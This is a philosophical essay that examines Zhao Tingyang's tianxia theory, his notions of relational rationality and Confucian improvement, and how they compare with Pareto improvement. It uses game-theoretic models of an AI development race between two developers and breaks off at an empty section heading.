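# Relational rationality, Confucian improvement and the AI race: what Zhao Tingyang's ideas add to the theory of cooperation

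## Zhao Tingyang's theory and the game theory needed to test it

Tianxia, "all under heaven", is an ancient Chinese word for the world. Since the early 2000s the philosopher Zhao Tingyang has used it to name his theory of world order, which describes a possible political system in which no one is an outsider. Much of the debate about the theory is over whether China's past was as Zhao describes it and what its government wants now. But Zhao also makes general claims about how it is rational to treat a rival whose loss can be your gain. Whether these claims are true does not depend on Chinese history, and they apply to firms and states competing to build powerful AI as much as to dynasties. We can check them on small numerical examples using some game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

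### Zhao and his books

Zhao (born 1961) comes from Guangdong in southern China. He studied at Renmin University and at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where he now works in the Institute of Philosophy, according to the biography in Freie Universität Berlin's *Zukunft der Weltordnung*. *Reconceptualizing International Order* (Xiong, Peterson and Braumoeller, 2024), which surveys Chinese theories of international relations, notes that his main interest early on was Western philosophy. That interest is evident in his work, which refers to Hobbes, Kant and Leibniz as well as Confucius and Laozi.

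Zhao first wrote down his theory of tianxia in English. In the foreword to *Alles unter dem Himmel*, Zhao (2020) recalls that the French anthropologist Alain Le Pichon pressed him to do this in 2000. He wrote two essays, leaving out many classical sources that he found too hard to translate. He published papers in Chinese in 2003, then reworked the two essays into *The Tianxia System* (2005), which became a bestseller in China. *A Political World Philosophy in terms of All-under-heaven (Tian-xia)* (Zhao, 2009) gave English readers a revised statement of the theory. A fuller book, which restored some of the missing sources, came out in Chinese in 2016. Its German translation appeared in 2020 and its English translation, *All under Heaven*, in 2021 (Zhao, 2021).

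Zhao says that his basic idea has stayed the same since 2005, but that his arguments have changed a good deal. Some of his vocabulary has also changed. The 2009 article often uses the word "harmony", which he now thinks is misleading. He prefers "compatibility", which requires only that different peoples and ways of life be able to coexist.

### All under heaven

Zhao's term tianxia combines three meanings: all the land under the sky, the shared sentiment of the peoples who live there (a general agreement of "hearts"), and a political institution responsible for order in the whole world. Tianxia exists only when all three coincide, as Zhao explains in Berggruen Institute's *Can This Ancient Chinese Philosophy Save Us From Global Chaos*, so by his standard the present world, which has only the land, is still a "non-world". Its states deal with one another through deterrence, sanctions and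 war. At a debate in Berlin in November 2019, published as *Berlin debates* by Zhao, Feger and colleagues, Zhao said tianxia would keep the existing states and add a layer above them, with a world constitution. The new layer would handle global problems, including nuclear weapons, climate change and AI, and states would still decide their domestic affairs.

Zhao's precedent is the Zhou dynasty, which overthrew the Shang about three thousand years ago. As Zhao tells it, a tribe of fewer than 70,000 people found itself at the head of roughly a thousand tribes, when the defeated Shang alone numbered more than a million. The Zhou could not control them by force, so they needed an order that the other tribes would want to keep. They built a network in which a central government settled disputes and looked after shared resources such as rivers, while the member states ran their own economies and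 kept their own customs. The central army was limited to twice the size of a large member's, so that the members could still rise against a bad ruler. The limits on the centre eventually undid the system. The stronger members grew ambitious, the centre was too weak to stop them, and in 221 BC the state of Qin conquered the rest. Zhao remarks that the Zhou order was too good to exist. But anybody who proposes an order of this type should explain what happens when a strong member stops cooperating, since that is how the one historical case he offers ended.

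Critics dispute tianxia both as history and as politics. The historian Peter Zarrow (2025), in *All under Heaven*, a review of the English edition, thinks that historical tianxia is best seen as a tool for legitimizing empire. Hopwood-Phillips (2025), in *Why "All Under Heaven" is Wrong*, calls the modern theory an apologia for Chinese exceptionalism.

Zhao now builds the theory on three concepts he calls "constitutional". They are the internalization of the world; relational rationality, which puts reducing mutual hostility ahead of pursuing exclusive gain; and Confucian improvement, a change in which each party improves if and only if all the others do.

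### Internalization of the world

Internalization means bringing all nations into one shared system, so that the world has, as Zhao told the sociologist Sari Hanafi, "no more negative externalities" (Hanafi (2024), in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*). A negative externality is a harm that someone's activity does to others without that person having to pay for it, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Zhao thinks such harms flourish when there are outsiders to push them onto, and a system that included the whole world would have no outsiders. He takes part of the idea from Leibniz, who called things "compossible" when they can exist together in the same world. In Zhao and Debray, *Tianxia*, he illustrates it with the coronavirus pandemic, in which no country could treat another's outbreak as a foreign matter.

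The definition combines three demands. The first is open membership. In the 2016 book, tianxia has no outside: no person counts as an intolerable stranger, no state or culture counts as an enemy, and those who have not joined have a standing invitation. The second is that negative externalities should end. Xiong and colleagues find a third, stronger demand in the theory, for a world in which all resources, technologies and knowledge are non-exclusive. None of these guarantees the others. A world body could admit every state and still let the rich ones dump their waste on the poor ones, and a polluter could pay in full for the damage he does without sharing his technology. The difference is very large for a company with an advanced AI model, which would have to answer for the harm the model does to others under the second demand but give the model away under the third. Zhao's own definitions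 of 2019 and 2023 emphasize externalities, and that version can also be quantified.

Régis Debray, the French philosopher and Zhao's co-author, asks in what language the world's constitution would be written under such a system, which supreme court would enforce it and who would choose the judges. He doubts that there can be unity without a dominating power, and he suspects that a "Pax Sinica" would replace the American one. Zhao replies that tianxia has no place for a king, because the system itself is king. He points to Switzerland, where language groups and cantons live together under a president whom some citizens cannot name. This reply partly answers the worry about a ruling nation, but it is a weaker answer to the question about the court, since Switzerland has a federal court whose rulings bind the cantons, and the Swiss had to agree on how to appoint its judges.

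### The race game

It is reasonable to hold Zhao to the standards of game theory because he appeals to them himself. In the 2015 foreword, he writes that ethics has still not refuted the rule that the strong eat the weak. A case against domination therefore cannot rest on ethics, and he looks to game theory to supply one.

Two AI developers, A and B, must each choose between racing and restraint, which means taking the time that safety work needs. They choose once, at the same time, and no court will enforce a promise between them. The numbers below are payoffs, which measure how good each outcome is for a player, counting everything that player cares about, such as money, safety or prestige. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

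| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. Racing is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, meaning the choice that is better for A whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by restraining. This game is known as the prisoner's dilemma.

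Even complete trust between the two developers would not make restraint the better choice for either of them. If A believes that B will restrain with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1, from racing. Racing is therefore better by exactly 1, however likely A thinks B is to restrain.

The table also shows the size of what Zhao calls a negative externality. When A switches from restraint to racing, B's payoff falls by 3, from 3 to 0 if B is restraining and from 4 to 1 if B is racing. A gains 1 in either case, and nothing in the game makes A bear any of B's loss.

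A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing course alone. The race game has only one, which occurs when both developers race. A developer that switches to restraint on its own lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing while the other holds back. Zhao complains in the 2009 article that cooperation among parties who start by assuming enmity can hardly get beyond Nash's equilibrium. The complaint is fair for the race game but too sweeping in general, because in some other games the best outcome for everyone is itself an equilibrium.

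### The stag hunt

One such game goes back to a story in Rousseau, and the legal scholar Luise Müller put it to Zhao at the Berlin debate. Several people go hunting. Each can catch a hare alone, but they can bring down a stag only if all of them take part. With two hunters and the following numbers, the game looks like this:

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
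| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither hunter has a dominant strategy. If B hunts the stag, A does best to join in (4 against 3). If B hunts a hare, A does best to hunt a hare too (3 against 0). The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and get 4 each, and one where both hunt hares and get 3 each. Both hunters prefer the first.

They may still fail to reach it. Hunting the hare brings a certain 3, while hunting the stag brings 4 if the partner turns up and nothing if he doesn't, so the stag is worth 4p on average, where p is the probability that he turns up. A should hunt the stag only if 4p is greater than 3, which means A must be more than 75 per cent sure of B. Two hunters who are each 70 per cent sure of the other will both settle for hares, although neither wants to cheat. Harm is also different in this game, because a hunter who deserts his partner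 for a hare lowers his partner's payoff by 4 and his own by 1, so he does it only out of caution.

Confidence that others will cooperate therefore helps a great deal in the stag hunt but not at all in the race game. Müller's challenge to Zhao was about how the players could gain that confidence. Good principles offer the prospect of good outcomes, but each party also needs assurance that the others will follow them. Müller asked whether providing that assurance would require a central power to punish those who do not.

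Zhao also uses the image of a stag hunt, which can be confused with Rousseau's. *The Whirlpool That Produced China*, published in English in 2024, describes the making of China as one long hunt, drawing on an old passage about the Qin empire losing its "stag" and the other states going after it. Hopwood-Phillips explains the image using the stag hunt game. But in the German edition of the 2016 book, the heading of a section on the same hunt describes a struggle for rule over the Central Plain, the heartland of early China. The hunters in that struggle compete to keep a single prize from one another, whereas Rousseau's can catch the stag only by working together.

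### Pareto improvement

Equilibrium concerns what players will do. To judge whether one outcome is better for the group than another, economists often use the *Pareto improvement*, named after Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and a strict one if every party gains.

In the race game, moving from both racing to both restraining, from (1, 1) to (3, 3), is a strict Pareto improvement. It is also the only Pareto improvement between any two cells of the table. Even the lopsided outcome (4, 0) admits none, because every move away from it leaves the lone racer worse off. An outcome that admits no Pareto improvement can therefore still be unfair. The stag hunt contains a Pareto improvement that is not strict. When A hunts the stag alone and B catches a hare, the payoffs are (0, 3). If A switches to catching a hare, they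 become (3, 3), so A gains 3 and B's payoff stays the same. Zhao considers the Pareto standard too weak and proposes Confucian improvement as a better one.

### The AI race in 2026

In an AI race, developers or states compete to be first with stronger AI and are tempted to cut safety to get there. By August 2026 the contest between the United States and China had tightened. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, and Washington was again debating export controls, semiconductor restrictions, spending on AI infrastructure and closer alliances around advanced technology. In July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, China had presented a World AI Cooperation Organization and pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who describes these events in China Daily's *Beyond the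 AI race* (2026), sees two competing visions, AI as a strategic asset to guard and AI as a public good to share, and credits China with the second. The commentary was written for a think tank backed by China's state-run English newspaper, so it is not neutral on that point, and giving a model away can also be a competitive move. Xiao accepts that the rivalry will continue, but asks the two governments to discuss safety standards, risk evaluation and crisis communication anyway.

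Whether this is a race game or a stag hunt depends on what people think the winner gets. Those who treat AI as a strategic asset usually suppose that a lead brings lasting military or economic power. If so, racing is the better choice whether or not the rival holds back, which makes this a race game. The stag hunt appeals to people who worry more about the technology than about the rival. Xiao's list of dangers includes loss of control, cyberattacks, biological misuse and military instability, none of which a country can manage alone. If these dangers would also harm the winner, then winning alone may be worse than a slower advance by both, and each side races mainly because it fears that the other will.

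These views differ in one number in the first table, the lone racer's payoff. If it falls from 4 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, restraint becomes the best answer to restraint (3 against 2), while racing is still the best answer to racing (1 against 0). The race game is then a kind of stag hunt, in which a developer should restrain itself if it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will too. But this requires both sides to see the payoffs that way. If A values winning alone at 2 and B still values it at 4, B will race whatever A does. Once A knows this, A's best answer is to race as well, and they are back at 1 each.

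## Relational rationality: avoiding mutual harm before seeking gain

A developer deciding whether to race will usually ask what it stands to gain, given what its rival is likely to do. This is individual rationality. Zhao thinks a rational agent should first work out how to keep itself and its rival from becoming enemies. He calls this relational rationality. Chen (2022), in *The "Relational Turn" in International Relations*, finds several versions of relational rationality among theorists who treat relations, rather than separate states, as the basic material of world politics. Zhao's version is easier to test because it states an order of priorities.

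### Hostility, harm and exclusive interest

Zhao has defined relational rationality many times in different words. At the Berlin debate, which he published with colleagues, he defined it as thinking that puts minimizing mutual hostility ahead of maximizing exclusive interest. His essay for the Berggruen Institute refers to "self-interest" instead of exclusive interest. Luise Müller, restating his view in Berlin, spoke of minimizing mutual harm. In an earlier essay, *The Ontology of Coexistence* (Zhao, 2012), the aim is to minimize conflict and maximize cooperation.

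Hostility is an attitude, or a policy that expresses one, while harm is a loss. In the race game, A's racing reduces B's payoff by 3 whether A hates B or is indifferent to it. Two laboratories whose staff are friends can still harm each other by racing, and two governments that detest each other may do each other no harm for decades. If Zhao's principle were only about attitudes, the friendly laboratories would satisfy it even while racing, so it has more force as a principle about harm. Zhao also defends it by pointing to the danger of retaliation, which is usually a response to injuries rather than feelings.

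Zhao calls an interest exclusive when one person monopolizes it. The 3 points that each developer gets from joint restraint are a shared interest. The lone racer's fourth point is exclusive, since A can have it only if B ends up with 0. If all self-interest comes second, developers must put off pursuing even the shared 3 points, which seems too strict. Under the "exclusive" wording, they must put off only the extra point. Zhao has mostly used that wording since 2019, but *Tianxia System for a Future World and Peace in the Future* (Zhao, 2024), an interview with a Russian journal, again puts reducing hostility before maximizing one's own interests. He adds that this favours everyone's interests in the long run.

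Zhao also varies what "mutual" modifies. He spoke to Hanafi of the "mutual minimization of hostility", which means that the parties minimize hostility together. A would then owe restraint only if B also shows restraint. The usual wording leaves open what A should do if B refuses, which is the hardest case for the principle.

It is also unclear how strict the priority is. A company that brings out a better product takes customers from a competitor and so harms it somewhat. If avoiding harm always came first, however small the harm and however large the gain, the company would have to keep its product off the market. Zhao can hardly mean this, because he also regards individual rationality as indispensable. Some harms must therefore be small enough to weigh against gains, but he does not say which.

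### The argument from coexistence

Müller had asked Zhao what conditions a fair coexistence requires, and he answered with an argument that he called abstract and metaphysical. It begins with the word "not". Mere existence poses no problem, he says, because all that anyone can say of it for certain is that it is. Once people had learned to say "not", they could imagine things being otherwise, and so they had to choose how to exist. From there the argument, as Zhao and colleagues give it, has four steps:

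1. To exist is to want to go on existing.
2. People exist only together with others.
3. Mutual security therefore ranks first among rational aims.
4. People should therefore minimize hostility before they maximize their own interests.

Zhao considers it almost true by definition that to exist is to want to go on existing. It is better taken as a generalization, since he lists exceptions himself. *The Ethical Turning of Confucian Politics* (Zhao, 2007) observes that people give up their lives for ideals, truth, religious missions, love and even beauty. Owners also give up a company's independent existence when a competitor offers a good enough price. And wanting to survive doesn't mean ranking survival above everything else. Someone who drives two hours to a concert accepts a small risk of death for an evening's pleasure, and few people would call him irrational.

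Zhao's claim that people exist only with others is obviously true of children, and he has a good case for adults too, since so much of what makes life worth living comes from other people. But needing some people does not mean needing everyone. An AI developer needs engineers, customers and chip suppliers, but it does not need its closest rival and might do better if the rival closed down. To include the rival, Zhao has to hold that disorder anywhere eventually reaches everyone. His 2009 article takes this view, quoting Lü Buwei, a prime minister of Qin in the third century BC, who wrote that no state can be safe in a disordered world. This is roughly right for pandemics but less so for wars, since Sweden and Switzerland stayed out of the fighting in both world wars. For AI it depends on the danger, since a system that nobody could control would threaten both developers, but the bankruptcy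 of one would not threaten the other.

The step to mutual security is the most doubtful. A person who wants to survive among others has reason to care about his own security. Whether he should also care about theirs depends on how he can best obtain his own, and people have often sought security by conquering their neighbours. Zhao rules this out in the Berggruen Institute essay, where he writes that everyone can live if and only if they let live, and that otherwise all will suffer retaliation they cannot bear. With this addition the step is sound, but only for rivals who can retaliate.

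Lastly, less hostility does not always bring more security. The hunters in Rousseau's story bear each other no ill will, but each still risks going hungry because he cannot be sure the other will cooperate. Two nuclear powers that threaten each other are hostile, yet both may be safer than if one disarmed alone. Zhao said in Berlin that deterrence and sanctions have never resolved a deep conflict. Even if that is true, his argument is about survival, and deterrence can keep people alive without resolving the conflict.

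The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than Zhao's principle, that when rivals can hurt each other badly and neither can become safe at the other's expense, each has a selfish reason to put avoiding harm first. Zhao himself told Müller that the principle fixed only a theoretical starting point and could not show which strategy works best in practice.

### Three readings in the race game

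Relational rationality could be a rule for choosing acts, a change in what agents want, or a demand on institutions. Zhao's writings give some support to each reading, and the readings lead to different conduct in the race game. In that game, each developer gets 3 if both restrain and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The table shows what developer A should do under several versions of the idea, with individual rationality in the top row for comparison.

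| What A goes by | If A expects B to restrain | If A expects B to race |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Race | Race |
| Least total harm | Restrain | Restrain |
| Smallest loss for whoever loses most | Restrain | Race |
| Own worst case | Race | Race |
| Own worst case, if mutual racing brings −10 each | Restrain | Restrain |
| Own payoff, if mutual trust is worth 2 to each | Restrain | Race |
| Own payoff, with a fine of 2 for racing | Restrain | Restrain |

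#### A rule for choosing acts

The simplest rule is to do whatever causes the least harm in total. A's racing always lowers B's payoff by 3 and raises A's by only 1, so under this rule A should restrain, even if it knows that B is racing. A then gets 0 and B gets 4, for a total of 4, compared with 2 if both race. B can take advantage of this by racing every time, and after ten games A has 0 and B has 40. It wouldn't help A if the rule became popular, because racing gives a player 1 more than restraint however likely the other side is to restrain.

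One way of counting harm avoids this. It takes joint restraint as the standard and counts any shortfall from 3 as a loss. If A restrains while B races, A loses 3 and B loses nothing. If both race, each loses 2. So when B races, A's restraint makes the total loss smaller (3 rather than 4) but the largest individual loss bigger (3 rather than 2). A developer that tries to keep the largest loss down will therefore restrain if its rival restrains and race if its rival races. This makes it much harder to exploit. Its rule is also arguably closer to the idea of *mutual* harm, since a small loss on one side cannot make up for a large one on the other. But two such developers will still end up with 1 each if each expects the other to race.

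Zhao's reason for putting security first suggests another rule. He writes in the Berggruen Institute essay that aversion to risk is much stronger under relational rationality than under individual rationality, and the publisher's description of his book *Redefining a Philosophy for World Governance* also pairs relational rationality with "rational risk aversion". The strictest form of risk aversion in game theory is the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is best. With these payoffs, the worst A can get is 0 from restraint and 1 from racing, so a cautious developer races, which is the conduct Zhao wants caution to prevent.

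The answer changes if mutual racing ends in disaster. Suppose it brings each developer −10, perhaps because both release systems that nobody can control, and the other payoffs stay the same. The worst outcome of racing is now −10, while the worst outcome of restraint is still 0, so the same caution favours restraint. It does so whenever mutual racing is worth less than 0, the payoff for holding back alone, which means that a developer would rather lose the race than share in the disaster.

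An ordinary self-interested developer might hold back here too. If B restrains with probability p, A can expect 3p from restraint and 4p − 10(1 − p), or 14p − 10, from racing. Racing is better only if p is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent. Maximin therefore makes a difference only to a developer that is nearly certain its rival will give way. It can still prevent a crash, because two self-interested developers who are both nearly certain of this will both race. But if B knows that A will hold back whatever happens, B can exploit that caution by racing and collect 4.

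In reality nobody knows whether the disaster would happen. If mutual racing brings −10 with probability d and 1 otherwise, its average payoff is 1 − 11d, which is negative once d exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A developer that followed maximin would restrain even if d were one in a billion, and the same reasoning would rule out everyday risks such as crossing a road. Zhao presumably wants a rule somewhere between maximising the average payoff and maximin, but he specifies it only as "much stronger". Maximin also gives A no guidance if one racer is enough to cause the disaster, because A's worst case is then −10 whatever it does.

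Zhao is also imprecise about risk aversion when he discusses John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Zhao claimed in Berlin that strictly risk-averse people would choose equal shares for all. But if equal shares give everyone 5, and an unequal system gives the worst-off 6 and the rest 10, then maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, favours the unequal system.

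#### A change in what agents want

In the 2012 essay, relational rationality looks more like a view about what is good for people. Zhao argues that most of a person's greatest interests, such as friendship, trust and a happy family, cannot be enjoyed alone. He would replace the idea of individual interests with "the interests accessible to the individual", which include the shared ones.

In Berlin, the philosopher Walter Pfannkuche asked Zhao what relational rationality could do that individual rationality could not. Zhao illustrated his answer with sums. Individual rationality, he said, can lead to 1 + 1 = 2, a fair division, which he thinks almost impossible. It can also lead to 1 − 1 = 0, in which both sides are ruined, or to 2 + 0 = 2, in which the winner takes everything. Relational rationality aims at 1 + 1 = 3, because a good relationship is worth something in itself to both parties.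 As examples, he describes how neighbours in the Chinese countryside used to help one another build houses without pay, take turns bringing in the harvest and give newlyweds money to set up home, without minding who benefited more. He adds that such customs have been disappearing since capitalism took hold in the 1990s.

Suppose each developer values a trusting relationship at 2, and that the relationship exists only if both restrain. Joint restraint is now worth 5 to each, which is more than the lone racer's 4. As with a smaller prize for the lone racer, the game becomes a kind of stag hunt, and A should restrain if it is more than 50 per cent sure that B will. In general, if trust is worth b to each developer, A should restrain if its confidence in B's restraint is greater than 1/b, which is 25 per cent when b is 4. When b is 1 or less, restraint is never the better choice, however confident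 A is.

Farmers who will need help with next year's harvest may well value trust this much. It is less clear that companies or ministries do, and what happened to the village customs suggests that people value trust less once they have other ways to get what they need. This reading also has a theoretical problem, because the payoffs in the race game already include everything the players care about. If A comes to care about trust, it is playing a different game, where it can decide what to do by individual rationality alone.

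#### A demand on institutions

Finally, the principle may be meant for the people who design institutions. In his 2009 article, Zhao makes a world institution the first priority of politics, and in Berlin he told Müller that he hoped for an institutional arrangement based on relational rationality. Suppose an authority fines any developer that races 2. A developer that races alone then gets 2, and if both race, each gets −1. Restraint is better whatever the rival does, since it yields 3 instead of 2 if the rival holds back and 0 instead of −1 if the rival races. Any fine above 1 would have this effect, even if the developers are as selfish as before. They also have good reason to pay for the authority, because if its inspections cost each of them 1, they still get 2 each instead of 1. But until somebody sets it up, neither developer has a reason to hold back.

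### One reasoner or a group

In his book, Zhao argues that an act is fully rational only if the agent has considered how everyone affected will respond. At the debate in Berlin, Stefan Gosepath, who teaches philosophy at Freie Universität Berlin, called this an important insight, but one that fits rational choice theory in its broad sense. He is right that it is not new. A player looking for a Nash equilibrium already considers how others will respond, and in the race game this leads A to race. Gosepath added that Zhao treats social life as a repeated game, in which individual rationality can itself lead people to cooperate. He therefore asked how Zhao's kind of rationality becomes collective. Does each individual reason from their own point of view, or do they all reason from the point of view of the whole, as a single agent would?

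In the race game, these points of view give opposite answers. An individual asks what it should do, given what the other may do, and concludes that it should race. A group of A and B would ask what "we" should do, compare the totals in the four cells (6, 4, 4 and 2), and choose restraint for both. But A and B are not a group merely because they would do better as one. If A holds back and B races, A gets nothing.

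According to Zhao and colleagues, Zhao replied that he did not want to turn individual rationality into collective rationality or to replace either. He said that economists and game theorists had reduced Kant's practical reason to individual calculation and removed its morality. He does not want to return to Kant, whose unconditional morality he considers too weak for most real situations. He holds that practical reason includes at least individual, collective and relational rationality, and that none of them can be reduced to the others. A community needs collective rationality to make decisions, and adding up individually rational choices often fails to produce it. Relational rationality is meant to resolve conflicts and balance the selfishness of individual rationality. Zhao considered adding Jürgen Habermas's communicative rationality, which seeks agreement through argument, but he thinks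 it is only individual rationality applied to conversation.

This explains what each kind of rationality is for, but not what A should do when they conflict, as they do in the race game. The Berggruen Institute essay partly answers this by giving relational rationality priority over individual rationality in politics and economics. One could reconcile the two statements by treating relational rationality as a filter. A would first discard the options that do avoidable harm to B, then choose whichever of the others suits it best. A would still decide many things by self-interest, such as which safe products to develop. In the race game, however, only restraint passes the filter, so A would again have to show restraint even when B races, unless harm that B has brought on itself does not count.

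Zhao's claim that relational rationality can't be reduced to individual rationality is also harder to establish than he suggests. Economists can describe any consistent pattern of choices as the pursuit of some set of preferences, so they could call a relationally rational developer an individually rational one who prefers peace. Zhao could reply that this gets the developer's reasons wrong, just as it would be wrong to say that someone keeps a promise to satisfy a preference for keeping promises. That is a fair point about reasons, but it makes no difference to a prediction of whether the developers will race.

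### A new golden rule

The traditional golden rule, in the negative form found in Confucius, forbids doing to others what you would not want them to do to you. Zhao told Hanafi that this rule is nearly perfect but gives the "I" one-sided authority to decide what is good. His own version forbids doing to others what *they* would not want done to them. In Chinese the two rules differ by a single character. Zhao derives his version from the premise that people exist only with others. In the 2024 interview he offers it as an ethical principle for a world that does not need a unifying faith.

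The two rules agree in the race game because neither developer wants the other to race. They differ when people want different things. For example, the old rule would allow a developer that is happy for anyone to copy its own published models to copy a rival's secret model. Under the new rule, it would have to ask whether the rival minds.

But the person affected can also misuse his authority. A fraudster would not want the police to arrest him, and a developer with a dangerous product would not want a rival to publish the test results. Zhao needs a way to set such objections aside. Elsewhere in the Berlin debate, he distinguishes what people want from what they need and criticizes democracy for following their wants. If wants are a poor guide in politics, it is odd to let them decide what one person may do to another.

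His theory of rights is more helpful. In *Berlin debates*, Zhao proposes that everyone receives all human rights in advance, at birth, and that someone who violates a right of others loses the corresponding right. If the golden rule had a similar condition, the fraudster could not appeal to it, and neither could a developer that was already racing. A would have to show restraint toward a rival that did the same, but could race against one that raced. This goes beyond what Zhao claimed in Berlin, but it fits his phrase "mutual minimization of hostility" and would make the rule much harder to exploit.

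### Why it is not love or altruism

Zhao draws on Confucius but does not ask rivals to love one another. Confucians traditionally hoped that people would first love their family, then extend that love to neighbours, the country and eventually the whole world. In the 2007 essay, Zhao argues that this "extended love" grows thinner as it spreads and disappears before it reaches strangers. Families also come into conflict with each other, just as individuals do. Zhao rejects the argument of Mencius, the later Confucian, that human nature is good because people feel compassion. He says compassion usually produces only small favours, whereas greed can make people disregard human life for a trifling profit. An ethical system needs a principle for dealing with strangers, and Zhao thinks that if it can handle them, other relationships will be comparatively easy. In *The self and the other*, Zhao (2008)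 also complains that universal principles in Confucian theory always disappear in specific circumstances.

Zhao has similar doubts about altruism, which means helping others for their sake even when it leaves the helper worse off. Müller noticed that Zhao's book praises people who rescue one another, and asked whether Zhao was relying on altruism to keep cooperation stable. Zhao answered that altruism is rare and fragile, and that there will probably never be enough altruists to sustain a social order. He presents relational rationality as good for those who practise it. The villagers, for example, gave gifts to get the best result while giving up as little as possible, not out of charity. He also told the Berlin philosophers that his three constitutional concepts are political and do not depend on ethical demands.

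Whether relational rationality differs from altruism depends on how we interpret relational rationality. Suppose B is racing. An altruist who cares as much about B's payoff as about its own will restrain, because 0 + 4 is more than 1 + 1. A developer that values mutual trust at 2 will race, because there is no trust to preserve. But a developer that minimizes total harm will restrain, as the altruist does, and lose as much by it. Zhao's 2012 essay blurs the difference further by counting unconditional help for people in difficulty among the obligations that make someone human.

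If altruists are as rare as Zhao believes, he cannot expect many developers to minimize total harm at their own expense. His 2007 essay favours the institutional reading. The Confucians hoped that people would imitate good examples, but Zhao objects that people imitate those who succeed. He quotes Shang Yang, a statesman of ancient Qin, who said that a benevolent man can be benevolent to others but cannot make them benevolent. Zhao's remedy is a system in which nobody can profit without virtue. In an AI race, this would mean no developer could make money from a powerful new model until it had done the safety work.

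## Confucian improvement compared with Pareto improvement

A system in which nobody can profit without virtue needs a test for acceptable gains. Zhao proposes Confucian improvement, under which a gain is acceptable only if everyone else gains too, and he considers it a better standard than Pareto improvement. But economists already have a name for a change that benefits everyone, which raises the question of whether Zhao's standard requires anything more.

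### From the Analects to "if and only if"

The idea comes from the sixth chapter of the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings. A disciple asks whether someone who helped all the people would count as humane. Confucius answers that even the sage kings would have found that hard. He says that a humane person who wishes to establish himself establishes others, and one who wishes to succeed helps others succeed. Readers usually take this as advice about conduct: my wish to get on in life should remind me that you have the same wish, and I should help you.

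Zhao takes the saying as a claim about when people gain. When Walter Pfannkuche quoted it to him in Berlin, Zhao replied that the popular translations are misleading and that "if and only if" is more accurate. The Chinese sentence contains no such phrase and joins the wish to the help with a word that means roughly "and so". Zhao's reading seems to owe more to his own theory than to the grammar. In the same debate, as Zhao and colleagues record it, he defines humaneness as the best relationship that any two people would agree on, and says it has the same structure as the logician's "if and only if". In a note to his 2009 article, he more cautiously calls his principle an extended version of a Confucian rule.

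Zhao's reading extends the saying considerably. Someone who helps others and gets nothing for it has done all that the saying asks on the usual reading, but Zhao doesn't count such help as a Confucian improvement, because only one party has gained.

Zhao also defines Confucian improvement sometimes by conduct and sometimes by results. In the essay published by Zhao and Debray, a person improves if and only if he *lets* others improve. Elsewhere, Zhao requires that the others actually improve. A developer could meet the first condition by not obstructing its rival, but fail to meet the second because the rival was badly managed and failed anyway.

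### Two formulations

The 2009 article defines harmony between two players in two parts. In a "Confucian equilibrium", each player benefits if the other benefits and loses if the other loses. In a "Confucian improvement", each reaches fulfilment if the other does, so promoting the other's fulfilment becomes each player's dominant strategy. This describes a lasting relationship more than a single event. Two people in a rowing boat have this relationship when both want to reach the shore, since whatever brings one closer also brings the other closer.

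Zhao (2008), in *An Introduction to All-under-heaven System*, had already given a similar formula in symbols, in which X obtains an improvement x+ if and only if Y obtains an improvement y+. Y therefore has to promote x+ to get y+. He called this a strengthened Pareto improvement and claimed that it alone could produce gains that were just for all and satisfied everyone equally.

The later formulation is simpler. It leaves out losses and dominant strategies, and it covers any number of people. Zhao told Hanafi that under Confucian improvement "everyone gets Pareto's improvement if anyone gets it". The wording is a little odd, because a Pareto improvement is a change for a whole group, so a single member cannot get one. Pfannkuche asked what it could mean for every person to get one. Presumably it means that every person ends up better off.

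### One change or every change

Read literally, Zhao's condition that each party gains if and only if all the others gain also holds when nobody gains. For example, it holds if two developers go from joint restraint to joint racing and their payoffs fall from (3, 3) to (1, 1). Zhao obviously does not want to call this an improvement, so we should add that at least one party gains. Everybody must then gain, because each party gains only if all the others do. Conversely, if everybody gains, both conditions hold. So for a single change, a Confucian improvement is the same as a strict Pareto improvement, a long-established concept in welfare economics, the branch of economics that compares how well off people are.

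The condition is far stronger if it has to hold for every possible change. B must then prefer one outcome to another whenever A does, so both must rank all the outcomes in the same order. In the race game, the developers agree on only one of the six pairs of outcomes, the pair (1, 1) and (3, 3). In the stag hunt, the players agree on three of the six, so they don't meet the condition either, even though both would most like to catch the stag together.

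The 2009 formulation demands more than the later one, which changes what each party has reason to do. The later one could be either a test for single changes or a requirement that every change must meet. Zhao's critics in Berlin mostly read it as a test, and most of the objections below are to that reading.

The stronger demand also fails whenever A can give B a coin, because that would make B better off and A worse off. The villagers Zhao admires, who took turns bringing in one another's harvests, would break the rule every day. When A helps with B's harvest, B gets his grain in but A gives up a day's work. Both are better off only over the whole season. Zhao therefore needs to apply his standard to sets of changes taken together, though his essay with Debray asks for institutions that let everyone improve "simultaneously".

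In his essay for the Berggruen Institute, Zhao offers the "Confucian optimum" as a more acceptable alternative to the Pareto optimum. A Pareto optimum is an outcome that admits no Pareto improvement. By analogy, a Confucian optimum should be an outcome that admits no Confucian improvement. But fewer changes count as Confucian improvements, so more outcomes count as optimal, which makes it easier to justify leaving things as they are. Suppose the only alternative to (3, 3) is (5, 3). Then (3, 3) is a Confucian optimum, even though A could have 2 more without B losing anything. Economists call this *weak* Pareto optimality.

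### Four changes from (3, 3)

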